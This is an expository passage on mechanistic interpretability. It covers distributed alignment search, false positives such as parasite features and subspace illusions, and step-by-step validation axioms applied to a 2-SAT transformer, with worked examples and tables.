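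Lu and colleagues sample only pairs in which V differs between base and source. Changing either input of an XOR flips its result, so the program predicts a flipped output bit for every pair. Random answers would score 0.5, and a swap that changed nothing would score close to 0. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* also includes pairs in which the variable has the same value in base and source, and the swap must leave the answer unchanged for these pairs.

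### Finding where the network keeps a variable

To run the test, a researcher has to know which part of the network's activations holds the carry. Copying single neurons can fail even when the network does have the variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that computes "p and q" using two neurons:

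h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. Let the base be p = 0, q = 1 and the source p = 1, q = 1. Copying p from the source should make the output true. (h₁, h₂) is (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Copying h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false.

The two neurons do contain p, but rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating them back makes the first coordinate equal to p. Copying that coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the answer becomes true.

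Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation. Its swap is

h̃ = h_b + R_r (R_rᵀh_s − R_rᵀh_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the activations at one place in the network on the base and the source, each a list of d numbers. R is a d × d rotation matrix, and R_r consists of its first r columns, which are perpendicular directions. The products R_rᵀh_s and R_rᵀh_b give the coordinates of the two activations along those directions. The formula replaces the base's coordinates with the source's and leaves the part of h_b perpendicular to those directions unchanged. In the two-neuron example, r is 1 and R_r is (0.94, 0.34). The coordinate is 1 on the source and 0 on the base, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base's activations.

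DAS trains the alignment by adjusting R with gradient descent to bring the network's outputs after the swap closer to the program's predictions. The network's weights stay fixed. Atticus Geiger and several co-authors developed this method in stages. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applied causal abstraction to networks, but researchers had to choose which neurons to swap. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) used swaps to train a network to follow a given program.

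### What the increment networks do

Lu and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, two attention heads per layer and about 404,000 weights on numbers of 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 bits, using five random seeds for each length. Each network trained on half of all possible numbers for lengths up to 16 bits, and on 25,000 numbers for 20 and 24 bits. Every network got every test number right.

For each variable, the researchers ran DAS after the attention heads and after the feed-forward block in each of the two layers. They fitted one direction (r = 1) separately at each output position, using 2,000 pairs, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. The table gives the average IIA for 16-bit numbers.

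| Place in the network | Retrieved bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, after attention | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, after feed-forward | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| Layer 2, after attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Layer 2, after feed-forward | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

The best scores appear in the order of the program's steps, first for the retrieved bit, then for the carry, then for the output. They fall only slightly with length, to 0.97, 0.95 and 0.96 at 24 bits.

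These three scores aren't equally informative. Only the output step follows the last feed-forward block, so copying the direction that step reads copies the finished answer. Any network that gets the task right should pass that test, whatever method it uses. Most ways of adding one also need the input bit, so the carry score provides most of the evidence for this particular program.

Lu and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a variable from the activations. The probes were at least 97% accurate, but swapping activations along the probes' directions gave an IIA of only 0.68 to 0.82. A network can contain information about a variable in a direction that later layers hardly use.

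The scores rose suddenly during training. On 16-bit numbers, the network had memorized its training examples by about step 1,800, but at step 12,500 the lowest of the three scores was still only about 0.56. By step 18,600 the lowest score was above 0.95, and the network could handle numbers it hadn't seen. The score for the retrieved bit rose first, then the score for the carry, then the score for the output. For more than 10,000 training steps, the network agreed with the program on every training input without following the program's intermediate steps. Comparing outputs on unseen numbers would also have revealed the mismatch, because the network got many of them wrong.

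### Problems with the controls

High scores would mean little if DAS could fit any program to any network. On an untrained transformer, all three variables scored about 0.5. Lu and colleagues also tried two wrong programs on the trained network, replacing the XOR in the last step with AND or OR. The scores for the output bit dropped to 0.52 and 0.54. But both programs give wrong answers, so comparing outputs alone would have ruled them out.

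The score for OR is also hard to reconcile with the procedure in the paper. OR and XOR differ only when the bit and the carry are both 1, which happens at about one position on average in a random 16-bit number. Copying the network's answer scored 0.97 for the XOR program, so it should score above 0.9 for the OR program. Another control, on a network trained to subtract one, has the same problem. Its output bit scored 0.52, although adding one and subtracting one give the same result for about seven bits in eight.

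The IIA of 0.92 for the carry in the last row of the table is puzzling too. The numbers 011 and 110 have different carries into the first bit, but both have a first output bit of 1. Copying the carry from either number into the other should change that bit to 0. The paper describes the output step as linear, so if copying in one direction lowers the network's score for "1", copying in the other direction raises it by the same amount. At most one of the two can succeed. Half of the sampled pairs should be like this, which limits the IIA to about 0.75.

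These problems don't directly affect the 0.98 for the retrieved bit or the 0.96 for the carry. But they suggest that the experiment differed from its description, so the results need independent replication.

### Telling apart programs with the same outputs

Another way to add one to a binary number is to find the last 0, change it to 1, change every 1 after it to 0, and copy the rest. If there is no 0, every bit becomes 0. This program and the carry program give the same output on every input, as `flip` and `count` do for parity.

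An intervention can distinguish the two programs. Suppose the base is 110, the source is 011, and we look at the first output bit. The source's carry is 1, so the carry program predicts 1 XOR 1 = 0. Instead of a carry, the other program uses whether a position comes before, at or after the last 0. In 011 the first position is the last 0, so copying that into the base gives an output of 1. Over random pairs with different carries, copying the position relative to the last 0 would produce the carry program's prediction 75% of the time. If the 0.96 holds up, it is good evidence against the last-zero method.

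Geiger and colleagues made such a comparison on a network trained to detect when two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal. They tested three programs that solve this task. A program that computes whether each pair is equal reached an IIA of 1.00, and one that computes this only for the first pair reached 0.99. A program that stores the identity of the first object never exceeded 0.55. The two high scores don't conflict, because a network that computes both equalities also computes the first.

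*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied a faster version of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds, which Alpaca did correctly 85% of the time. Two programs that compare the price with one or both bounds scored at least 0.85. A program that uses the midpoint of the interval and one that stores the interval as a single variable peaked at about 0.72. Random rotations scored about 0.60 for the latter two programs, which weakens the support that 0.72 gives them.

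*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model might reach February by moving six steps round a circle of twelve months, or by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to a month.

The researchers used DAS to search the model's activations for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary addition, with 3,584 pairs for fitting and 512 for testing in each task. They found 8 to 16 directions, out of 4,096 dimensions. The table gives the IIA for the two inputs just before the feed-forward block of layer 18 and for the answer just after it.

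| Task | Starting value | Amount to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

These scores show where the model does the calculation, but not which method it uses. To find out, Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model then output the sum, such as 14 for six months after August, or that sum plus 100. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the model output different numbers for them, which it wouldn't have done if it had only moved round a circle of twelve months.

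The test also helped explain some of the model's mistakes. In 63% of swaps from month questions that the model answered wrongly, the sum was still correct, so the error came in converting it to a month. The DAS scores cover only questions the model answered correctly, which were 65% of the month questions.

### What the average leaves out

IIA is an average over sampled pairs, so it can miss rare failures, just as match accuracy can. Long carries are rare. Of the 65,536 16-bit numbers, only two have a carry into the first bit: a 0 followed by fifteen 1s, and sixteen 1s. Every pair that tests this carry must include one of those two numbers, so 1,000 pairs provide much less variety than you might expect.

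For 24-bit numbers, Lu and colleagues drew a pool of 50,000 from the 16.8 million possible. Only two of the possible numbers produce a carry into the first bit, and the chance that the pool contained either was about 0.6%. Unless the researchers added such numbers deliberately, they probably couldn't test that carry. The perfect test accuracy doesn't rule out errors in the first few bits either, because a network that always copied the first four bits but was otherwise correct would have about a 98% chance of getting all 25,000 test numbers right.

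A middling score can also combine complete success on some inputs with failure on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C". DAS found a direction partway through the network that seemed to hold the final answer, with an IIA of about 0.78. The researchers then grouped inputs by whether swaps between them worked. The largest group contained mainly inputs where "A and B" was false, which makes the answer equal to C, so the direction seemed to track C rather than the whole formula. Adding "A and B" to the program as a separate variable gave a better description of the network.

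Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) point out in *PLOT* that a high IIA supports a match on the pairs tested but doesn't prove an exact one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a high IIA can also be a false positive, using grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. A low score is inconclusive too, because the network may lack the variable or the search may have missed the right directions. For example, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a DAS search for the carry in two versions of a language model that writes out its additions. The IIA on new problems was 1.6% for one version and 12.5% for the other, which leaves both explanations open.

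The test also covers only the variables that someone proposes. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. They found directions with an IIA of 1.00 for a variable that records whether one word implies the other, as "dog" implies "mammal". A search within those directions showed that the network was storing the identities of the two words there and had not yet computed the relation between them. The variable still scored 1.00 because copying both identities also determines the relation that the network computes later.

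The carry in the increment networks could hide a similar detail. A single direction can't easily hold fifteen separate bits, but it can hold their average. The carry is 1 exactly when that average is 1, so copying the average would also copy the carry and could score just as well. A network that relies on the average has to distinguish 14/15 from 1 on 16-bit numbers and 22/23 from 1 on 24-bit numbers, so it might start to fail as the numbers get longer. The three-step program doesn't reveal this possible failure, because it computes the carry exactly at any length.

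## Carrying in addition and false positives in the test of intermediate steps

Even if the increment networks store an average instead of a carry, they would still use the direction that the researchers swapped. Sutter and colleagues describe a worse mistake, in which interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the program's answer, can be high for a variable the network doesn't normally use. They call such a variable a parasite feature, and their main example is the carry in two-digit addition.

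### A carry in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. It might use the school method, which adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if their sum is more than 9, and adds the carry to the tens. The interpretability benchmark MIB treats this carry as a variable that the model plausibly uses.

A test for the carry can use 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source. The base has a carry of 1 and the answer 91, while the source has a carry of 0. Copying the source's carry into the base should remove the extra ten and change 91 to 81.

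Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns where in the activations a variable sits. It normally uses a rotation as its alignment map, and with rotations it had failed to find the carry. Sutter and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which can also stretch the plane formed by the first two coordinates after the rotation. The swap then copies the first coordinate. They fitted the map on 34,400 pairs of additions and tested it on 1,000 new pairs. At layer 20, the swaps reliably changed the answers as the carry program predicts.

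### Linking two unrelated directions

Suppose one direction in the activations separates additions with a carry from those without. Another direction changes the answer by 10 if a researcher pushes the activations far enough along it. The network may never connect the two, but an alignment map can. Under an invertible linear map, a swap of one coordinate has the form

h′ = h_b + ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩ · w

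The map subtracts the base's activations h_b from the source's activations h_s, takes the inner product of the difference with r, ⟨r, h_s − h_b⟩, and adds that multiple of w to h_b. In a rotation, r and w are the same direction, but other linear maps can read from one direction and write to another.

To illustrate the effect, suppose an invented network has a coordinate d along the separating direction and a coordinate s along the steering direction. Additions with a carry have d between 1.1 and 1.3, and those without have d between −1.3 and −1.1. On ordinary additions, s stays between −1 and 1, where it has no effect on the answer. If s rises above 5, the network adds 10 to its answer, and if s falls below −5, it subtracts 10.

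Now suppose the map copies d from the source and also adds five times the change in d to s. If d is 1.2 for 27 + 64 and −1.2 for 18 + 11, the swap lowers s by 12 and the answer drops from 91 to 81. A swap between two additions that both have a carry changes s by at most 1, so the answer stays the same. The IIA is 100%. But no ordinary addition moves s far enough to affect the answer, so this network must carry some other way.

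Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map like this exists under three conditions:

- Steerability. There is a direction ψ_SD and a threshold δ_steer > 0 such that the network gives one output when the coordinate along ψ_SD is above δ_steer and the other output when it is below −δ_steer.
- Discrimination. There is a direction ψ_DD and a threshold δ_disc > 0 such that the coordinate along ψ_DD is above δ_disc for every input with the feature and below −δ_disc for every input without it.
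- Sufficient separation. The two directions don't lie along the same line, and ε_gap/ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer)/(2δ_disc).

In the last condition, ε_max is the largest absolute value of the steering coordinate on any ordinary input, ε_gap is the smallest distance between an ordinary input's steering coordinate and the steering threshold, and ε_spread is the largest difference along ψ_DD between two inputs of the same class. The inequality ensures that some multiplier is large enough for a swap between classes to cross the steering threshold, but small enough that a swap within a class doesn't. In the invented network, with δ_disc = 1, the left side is 4/0.2 = 20 and the right side is (1 + 5)/2 = 3, so any multiplier between 3 and 20 works.

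The proof also requires the program and the network to agree on ordinary inputs. The theorem doesn't list this as a condition, but it follows from passing every swap, because copying an input's activations into a run on that same input changes nothing.

A similar theorem covers rotations, but its conditions are stricter because a rotation can't amplify a difference. One condition is δ_disc > ε_max + δ_steer, which the invented network fails by a wide margin. In the example, a rotation could lower s by only 1.2, half the difference in d.

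### Evidence that Llama doesn't use this carry

To test whether Llama uses the carry when it adds, Sutter and colleagues moved the activations of randomly chosen additions to points all over the fitted plane and recorded how the answers changed. Additions with and without a carry formed two groups along one diagonal of the plane. The answers stayed the same around both groups, so moving an addition with a carry to where additions without one normally lie didn't remove the extra ten. The answers rose or fell by 10 only when the activations moved along the other diagonal. They made the same kind of map for a step that the smaller model Pythia-1B does use, choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject. There, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce their verb forms.

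They then removed the plane from Llama's activations. Accuracy on two-digit addition was 99.1% normally and 98.8% with the plane removed. Removing random planes instead gave 99.12% ± 0.13 over ten trials. The drop of 0.3 points is larger than the variation between random planes, so it may be real, but losing the carry would cause a much larger drop. If all ones digits are equally likely, 45% of additions need a carry, so a model that never carried would get only about 55% right. Sutter and colleagues note that later components can compensate for a removed one, so the result is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama doesn't use this plane to carry.

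In a further test, they fitted the map to wrong programs, in which swapping the carry changes the answer by some number n from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With n = 3, for example, the swap should turn 91 into 88. All nine programs reached an IIA of at least 96.6%, so IIA could not rule them out. These programs are better controls than the AND and OR programs that Lu, Schmidt and Zhao tried on the increment networks, because they give the correct sum on every ordinary addition, so comparing outputs can't rule them out.

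Llama may still compute a carry somewhere and store it in a form that no linear map can isolate, or it may use a different method of addition.

### Gender and verb number

Sutter and colleagues also tested an implausible program, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". A competent language model has no such step, but swapping "gender" with the stretched map in Pythia-1B still strongly affected the model's preference between singular and plural verbs in held-out sentences.

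Results in two other models suggest that standard DAS can also produce false positives. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best stretched map multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best rotation. In GPT-2 medium, rotations did as well as stretched maps, and the best one multiplied the odds by about 13.

Another program determined a review's sentiment from its topic, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. Swapping the topic made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the other answer in Llama. This test used nouns and adjectives that had not been used to fit the map.

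Comparing outputs would immediately rule out these two programs, since the model doesn't write "the woman are". The carry is more worrying because it is a plausible step in a program that gives the right answers.

### Maps that can match anything

If stretching one plane is enough to create a parasite, a map with no restrictions should be able to do much more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it can match any program to any network under five assumptions:

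- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to every variable in the program.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a swap usually produces a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces. The map can translate this combination back into any activations, including ones that lead to the answer the program predicts. In effect, the map carries out the program, and the network only outputs the result.

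Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using small invertible neural networks. In one experiment, they used Geiger and colleagues' equality task, which compares two pairs of objects, on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, the scores for programs that compute whether one or both pairs are equal fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores the variables. With the non-linear maps, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so they no longer showed this. The most flexible maps also scored over 80% on networks with random, untrained weights.

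Another experiment used the task of naming the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The variable was whether the giver is named first or second. Of the Pythia language models tested, which had 31 to 410 million weights, only the two largest learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but its IIA was nearly perfect at every step tested, including before training.

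The untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Comparing their outputs with the program's would also have revealed the mismatch. The theorem is a bigger problem for networks that do solve the task, because their outputs match the program's and the map can still fit a method that the network doesn't use.

A map can exist in theory but be hard to learn. For the equality task, a program that stores the identity of the first object scored around 50% with every kind of map. The non-linear map fitted over 99% of the training pairs when there were only 1,000, but never more than 55% when there were 1.28 million.

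Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A test restricted to linear maps will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks do this. But removing the restriction can let almost anything pass, and there is no agreed principle for how much flexibility to allow.

### The dispute over subspace illusions

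Researchers were arguing about false positives from ordinary rotations before either of these papers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that a swap can create a pathway instead of revealing an existing one. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Only h₃ carries the input to the output, because h₁ is multiplied by 0 and h₂ is always 0.

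With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden numbers from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ would have given the same output. The swap used the variation in h₁ to activate h₂, which the network never does by itself.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. They used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. For comparison, they searched the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how far each swap reduced GPT-2's average preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

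| What the swap copied | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero. Copying everything there slightly strengthened the right answer.

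Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the feed-forward direction was never a match. Swapping it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one component that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, but the objection about low scores doesn't apply to the carry in Llama, where even the wrong programs passed 96% of swaps.

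Wu and colleagues also argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is a bad test, because genuine variables can have such a part too. In the copying network, applying this test to h₃ gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the effect. The misleading direction keeps 40%, so the test ranks it above h₃. Makelov and colleagues rescale what remains to full length before swapping, but then both directions give 5, so neither version of the test distinguishes them in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, since rotating the hidden numbers exchanges the roles of the directions. They argue that this defence doesn't work for GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix separate components.

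The last row of the table is better evidence for their view. If the feed-forward block passes on the name's position, copying all its activations should pass on the source's position. The block could contain two signals about position that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues predict directions like this in every feed-forward block between two components that communicate, and they find it implausible that all these blocks contain such a pair.

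A parasite feature can exist even when later weights use every part of it. The model may use the direction that separates the inputs for another purpose, as it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". The result is misleading because the network doesn't connect this direction to the one that changes the output.

The test can also accept several incompatible explanations of one network, a separate problem called non-identifiability. This happened with the two parity algorithms that Méloux, Portet and colleagues tried. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out one reason why IIA can't always choose between explanations: it uses only the answer a program predicts after a swap, not the steps inside the program. Non-identifiability and parasites can occur together, as in Llama, where all nine wrong programs passed. They can also occur separately, because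 a single program might fit in only one place and still be a parasite there.

### What each safeguard catches

Researchers have proposed four main safeguards, and the experiments above give some idea of which false positives each would catch.

| False positive | Allow only rotations | Remove the subspace | Try wrong programs | Use new kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giver's position in untrained Pythia models | Yes | Not applicable | Untested | Yes |
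| Carry in Llama | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender controlling verb number | Not in GPT-2 medium | Not applicable | Untested | No |
| Name position in GPT-2's feed-forward block | No | Probably | Untested | No |

Allowing only rotations is the easiest safeguard to apply, and it prevents the most extreme cases. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for this reason, but linear maps miss any variable stored non-linearly.

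Removing the subspace tests whether the network needs it. This only works if the network can already do the task, so it can't be applied to untrained models or to the gender program. The test can also mistake a parasite for a variable the network uses. If the network normally uses the steering direction, removing it will damage performance, even though the separating direction plays no part in the damage. And a variable that the network does use may look unnecessary if another component can take over.

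One can test whether the map is too flexible by scoring wrong programs that agree with the network on ordinary inputs. If they score as well as the proposed program, its high score is little evidence that it is correct. The proposed program could still be correct, because the same map might find one variable that the network really computes and nine that it doesn't.

Testing on new inputs reveals maps that have memorized their training data. In the recipient task, the non-linear map worked on new sentences in the untrained 410-million-weight model, but failed when the sentences also used new names. In the trained model, it still scored 100% with new names, and a rotation scored reasonably well. Parasites pass this test because the directions they link also exist for new inputs. The direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block kept its effect with new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

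Passing all four would still not show how the network connects the variable to its output. To show this, researchers have to find which components write to the direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the residual stream. The attention heads known to signal the name's position write to that direction. The direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects where the later heads attend, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. For a carry in Llama, the equivalent would be to find one component that computes the carry from the ones digits and another that uses it to set the tens digit.

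## A 2-SAT solver checked step by step

Tracing a carry from the components that compute it to the ones that use it would mean checking a chain of steps instead of one variable. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues proposed tests for such chains in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (2024). They applied the tests to a small transformer that solves logic problems, checking each step of an extracted program both alone and in sequence with the earlier steps.

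### The task and the program

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining two literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Here is a small example:

(x₀ ∨ x₁)(¬x₀ ∨ x₁)(¬x₁ ∨ x₂)

The first two clauses force x₁ to be true whatever x₀ is, and the third then forces x₂ to be true. Setting all three variables to true satisfies the formula. Adding the clause (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) makes it unsatisfiable, because x₂ would also have to be false.

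The network's formulas have ten clauses and up to five variables, which gives 2⁵ = 32 assignments to consider. After reading a formula and a colon, the network predicts a token for "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". It has two layers and was right on 99.76% of test formulas, half of them satisfiable. In outline, the extracted program is:

```python
def parse(tokens):
    return [(tokens[4*i + 1], tokens[4*i + 2]) for i in range(10)]

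def evaluate(clauses):
    return [rule(clauses) for rule in neuron_rules]

def decide(results):
    return any(results)
```

The researchers found `parse` by looking at attention in the first layer, where the second literal of each clause attends mainly to itself and the first literal. They also calculated from the weights that, for every possible formula, most of this attention stays within the clause. The first clause is an exception, but its remaining attention goes to the opening bracket, which carries no information.

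Attention revealed much less about the second layer, so the researchers examined its feed-forward block. Only 34 of the 512 neurons noticeably affect the answer, and all of them push it towards "satisfiable". Each neuron responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. One strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable", which is why `decide` uses `any`.

The researchers wrote two versions of the 34 rules. A simple rule is true if any assignment on a short list satisfies the formula. A tree rule comes from a small decision tree fitted to the neuron's activity, and it can also include assignments that switch the neuron off if they satisfy the formula. For neuron 36, the simple rule is true if TTFFF satisfies the formula, where the letters give the values of x₀ to x₄. The tree rule also requires that FTFTF doesn't satisfy it.

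### Translating between activations and clauses

The program handles clauses and truth values, while the network handles lists of numbers. Palumbo and colleagues translated between them using ideas from abstract interpretation, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s for analysing software without running it on every input. For example, an analyser might keep only the sign of each number. Two numbers with the same sign never have a negative product, so the analyser can conclude, without trying any value of x, that x·x is never negative.

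The method uses an abstraction map α, which turns a concrete value into an abstract one, such as −7 into "negative", and a concretization map γ, which goes the other way. In software analysis, γ returns every concrete value that fits the abstract one, but for a network it returns a single set of activations that can stand in for the real ones. The guarantee is also weaker, because Palumbo and colleagues allow errors on a share ε of sampled inputs, while software analysis usually covers every possible run.

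After the first layer, α maps the activations at each clause's second literal to the possible clause whose stored average is most similar. In the other direction, γ sets the activations at that position to the clause's stored average and all other positions to their usual averages. For each of the 34 neurons, α returns "true" when the activation exceeds 0.5, and γ sets the activation to 2 for "true" and 0 for "false".

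### The four axioms

Suppose the network and the program have the same number of steps. Let Tᵢ(x) be the network's state after i steps on input x, and Hᵢ(x) the program's value after i steps. Let hᵢ be the program's i-th step alone, Rᵢ the remainder of the network after step i, and N(x) the network's output. The axioms must hold for every i, with x drawn from a stated distribution.

- Prefix equivalence. The program's first i steps, run in sequence, predict the network's state: Pr[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(x)] ≥ 1 − ε.
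- Component equivalence. Step i of the program predicts the network's next state from the network's actual previous state: Pr[αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Prefix replaceability. Replacing the network's first i steps with the program's leaves the output unchanged: Pr[N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(x)))] ≥ 1 − ε.
- Component replaceability. Replacing only step i leaves the output unchanged: Pr[N(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε.

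Component equivalence rules out a step that does something different from the network's step, even if the final answers are right. Prefix equivalence rules out a program whose steps are each nearly right but whose errors build up. Prefix equivalence also limits component errors, because if the program's values match the network's before and after a step, that step must have been right. The component test is still useful for finding which step caused a mismatch.

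The replaceability axioms rule out a program that predicts the state but omits something later layers need. An interchange intervention changes one variable and keeps the rest of the state, whereas γ rebuilds the whole state from the program's value, so anything the program omits is lost. Component replaceability detects an omission in a single step, and prefix replaceability detects omissions and errors that cause problems only when several steps run in sequence.

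### What the tests found

The table gives a 95% confidence upper limit on the error for each axiom. "Simple" and "tree" refer to the two versions of the rules.

| Axiom | Parse | Evaluate, simple | Evaluate, tree | Decide, simple | Decide, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 30.9% | 18.2% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
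| Prefix replaceability | 4.18% | 0.29% | 1.28% | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| Component replaceability | 4.18% | 0.29% | 1.28% | 0.43% | 0.43% |

The parser predicted the clauses correctly for all 80,000 test formulas, so the 0.004% error is just the 3/n upper limit. This result treats (x₀ ∨ x₁) and (x₁ ∨ x₀) as the same clause. If order counts, the error is 84.9%, but order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second layer. Even so, replacing the first layer with the parser changed the network's answer on about 4% of formulas. The network's real state after the first layer must therefore contain something that the list of clauses omits and the network sometimes uses.

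The evaluation step has the opposite pattern: prediction is poor, but replacement is harmless. The prediction test is strict because all 34 truth values must be right. If mistakes were independent, an error of 18.2% would correspond to only about 0.6% per neuron. But half the test formulas are unsatisfiable, which makes every rule false, and these formulas are probably easier to predict. The error on satisfiable formulas could therefore be as high as 36%.

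The low replacement errors for this step are weak evidence of how the network works. Because γ sets each "true" neuron to 2, one is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable". The altered network therefore just returns the program's answer, which is why the same 0.29% and 1.28% appear under "Decide". A program that solved the formula by a different method, then set all 34 values to its answer, would have equally low replacement errors. When Palumbo and colleagues left out this boost, the errors rose to 13.5% for the simple rules and 24.9% for the trees. The evidence that the network checks assignments comes mainly from predicting the neurons, where the errors are largest.

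The tree rules predict the neurons better than the simple rules do, but they predict the answer less well. The simple rules together list all 32 assignments, so that program is always right and differs from the network only when the network is wrong. The tree rules omit TFTFF and TTTFT as reasons to answer "satisfiable", so that program wrongly rejects any formula that only those assignments satisfy. On roughly 1% of formulas, the network is right and the tree program is wrong.

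A 2025 version of the paper, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also applies the axioms to a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already explained this network as converting the numbers to angles and adding the angles. The program's intermediate values are cosines and sines. When these were not rounded, the equivalence axioms failed on every input. For the step that combines the angles, the error was still 100% after rounding to one decimal place. The states matched well only when the researchers treated two states as equal if swapping them changed neither the network's behaviour nor the program's. This made the test of prediction at that step much closer to a test of outputs.

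The choice of α also affects whether a wrong program passes. Suppose a network stores 1/x, where x is always positive, but the program represents the stored value as x. Swapping values between inputs can't distinguish the two, because either number determines the other. Requiring α to be linear exposes the error, because a straight line crosses the curve of 1/x at no more than two points, so α can convert at most two values correctly. An unrestricted α could calculate 1/x itself, and the wrong program would pass. Sutter and colleagues found the same problem with flexible alignment maps.

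### How errors combine

The program's value after a step can be wrong only if it was already wrong before the step or the step itself fails on the network's actual state. This gives

chain error after step i + 1 ≤ chain error after step i + error of step i + 1

If four steps each fail on 2% of inputs, the chain can be wrong on up to 8%. It reaches 8% when the steps fail on different inputs. Independent failures would give 1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%. If all four steps fail on the same inputs and no later step corrects an error, the total is 2%. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar range for training labels assembled from several predictions. If each prediction is wrong on 10% of problems, the combined labels can be anywhere from 90% correct to, with enough predictions, all wrong.

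Later steps can also hide earlier errors. For the tree version of the 2-SAT program, the component errors add up to 18.6%, but the final answer is wrong on at most 1.28% of formulas because `any` needs only one correct "true". To test how errors spread, Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parser's clauses with random ones. Since a formula has ten clauses, this raised the parser's error to about 9.5%. The component errors of the later steps stayed the same because those tests still used clauses read from the network. The prefix error for the final answer rose from 1.28% to 3.15%, far below the 28% limit given by the sum of the component errors.

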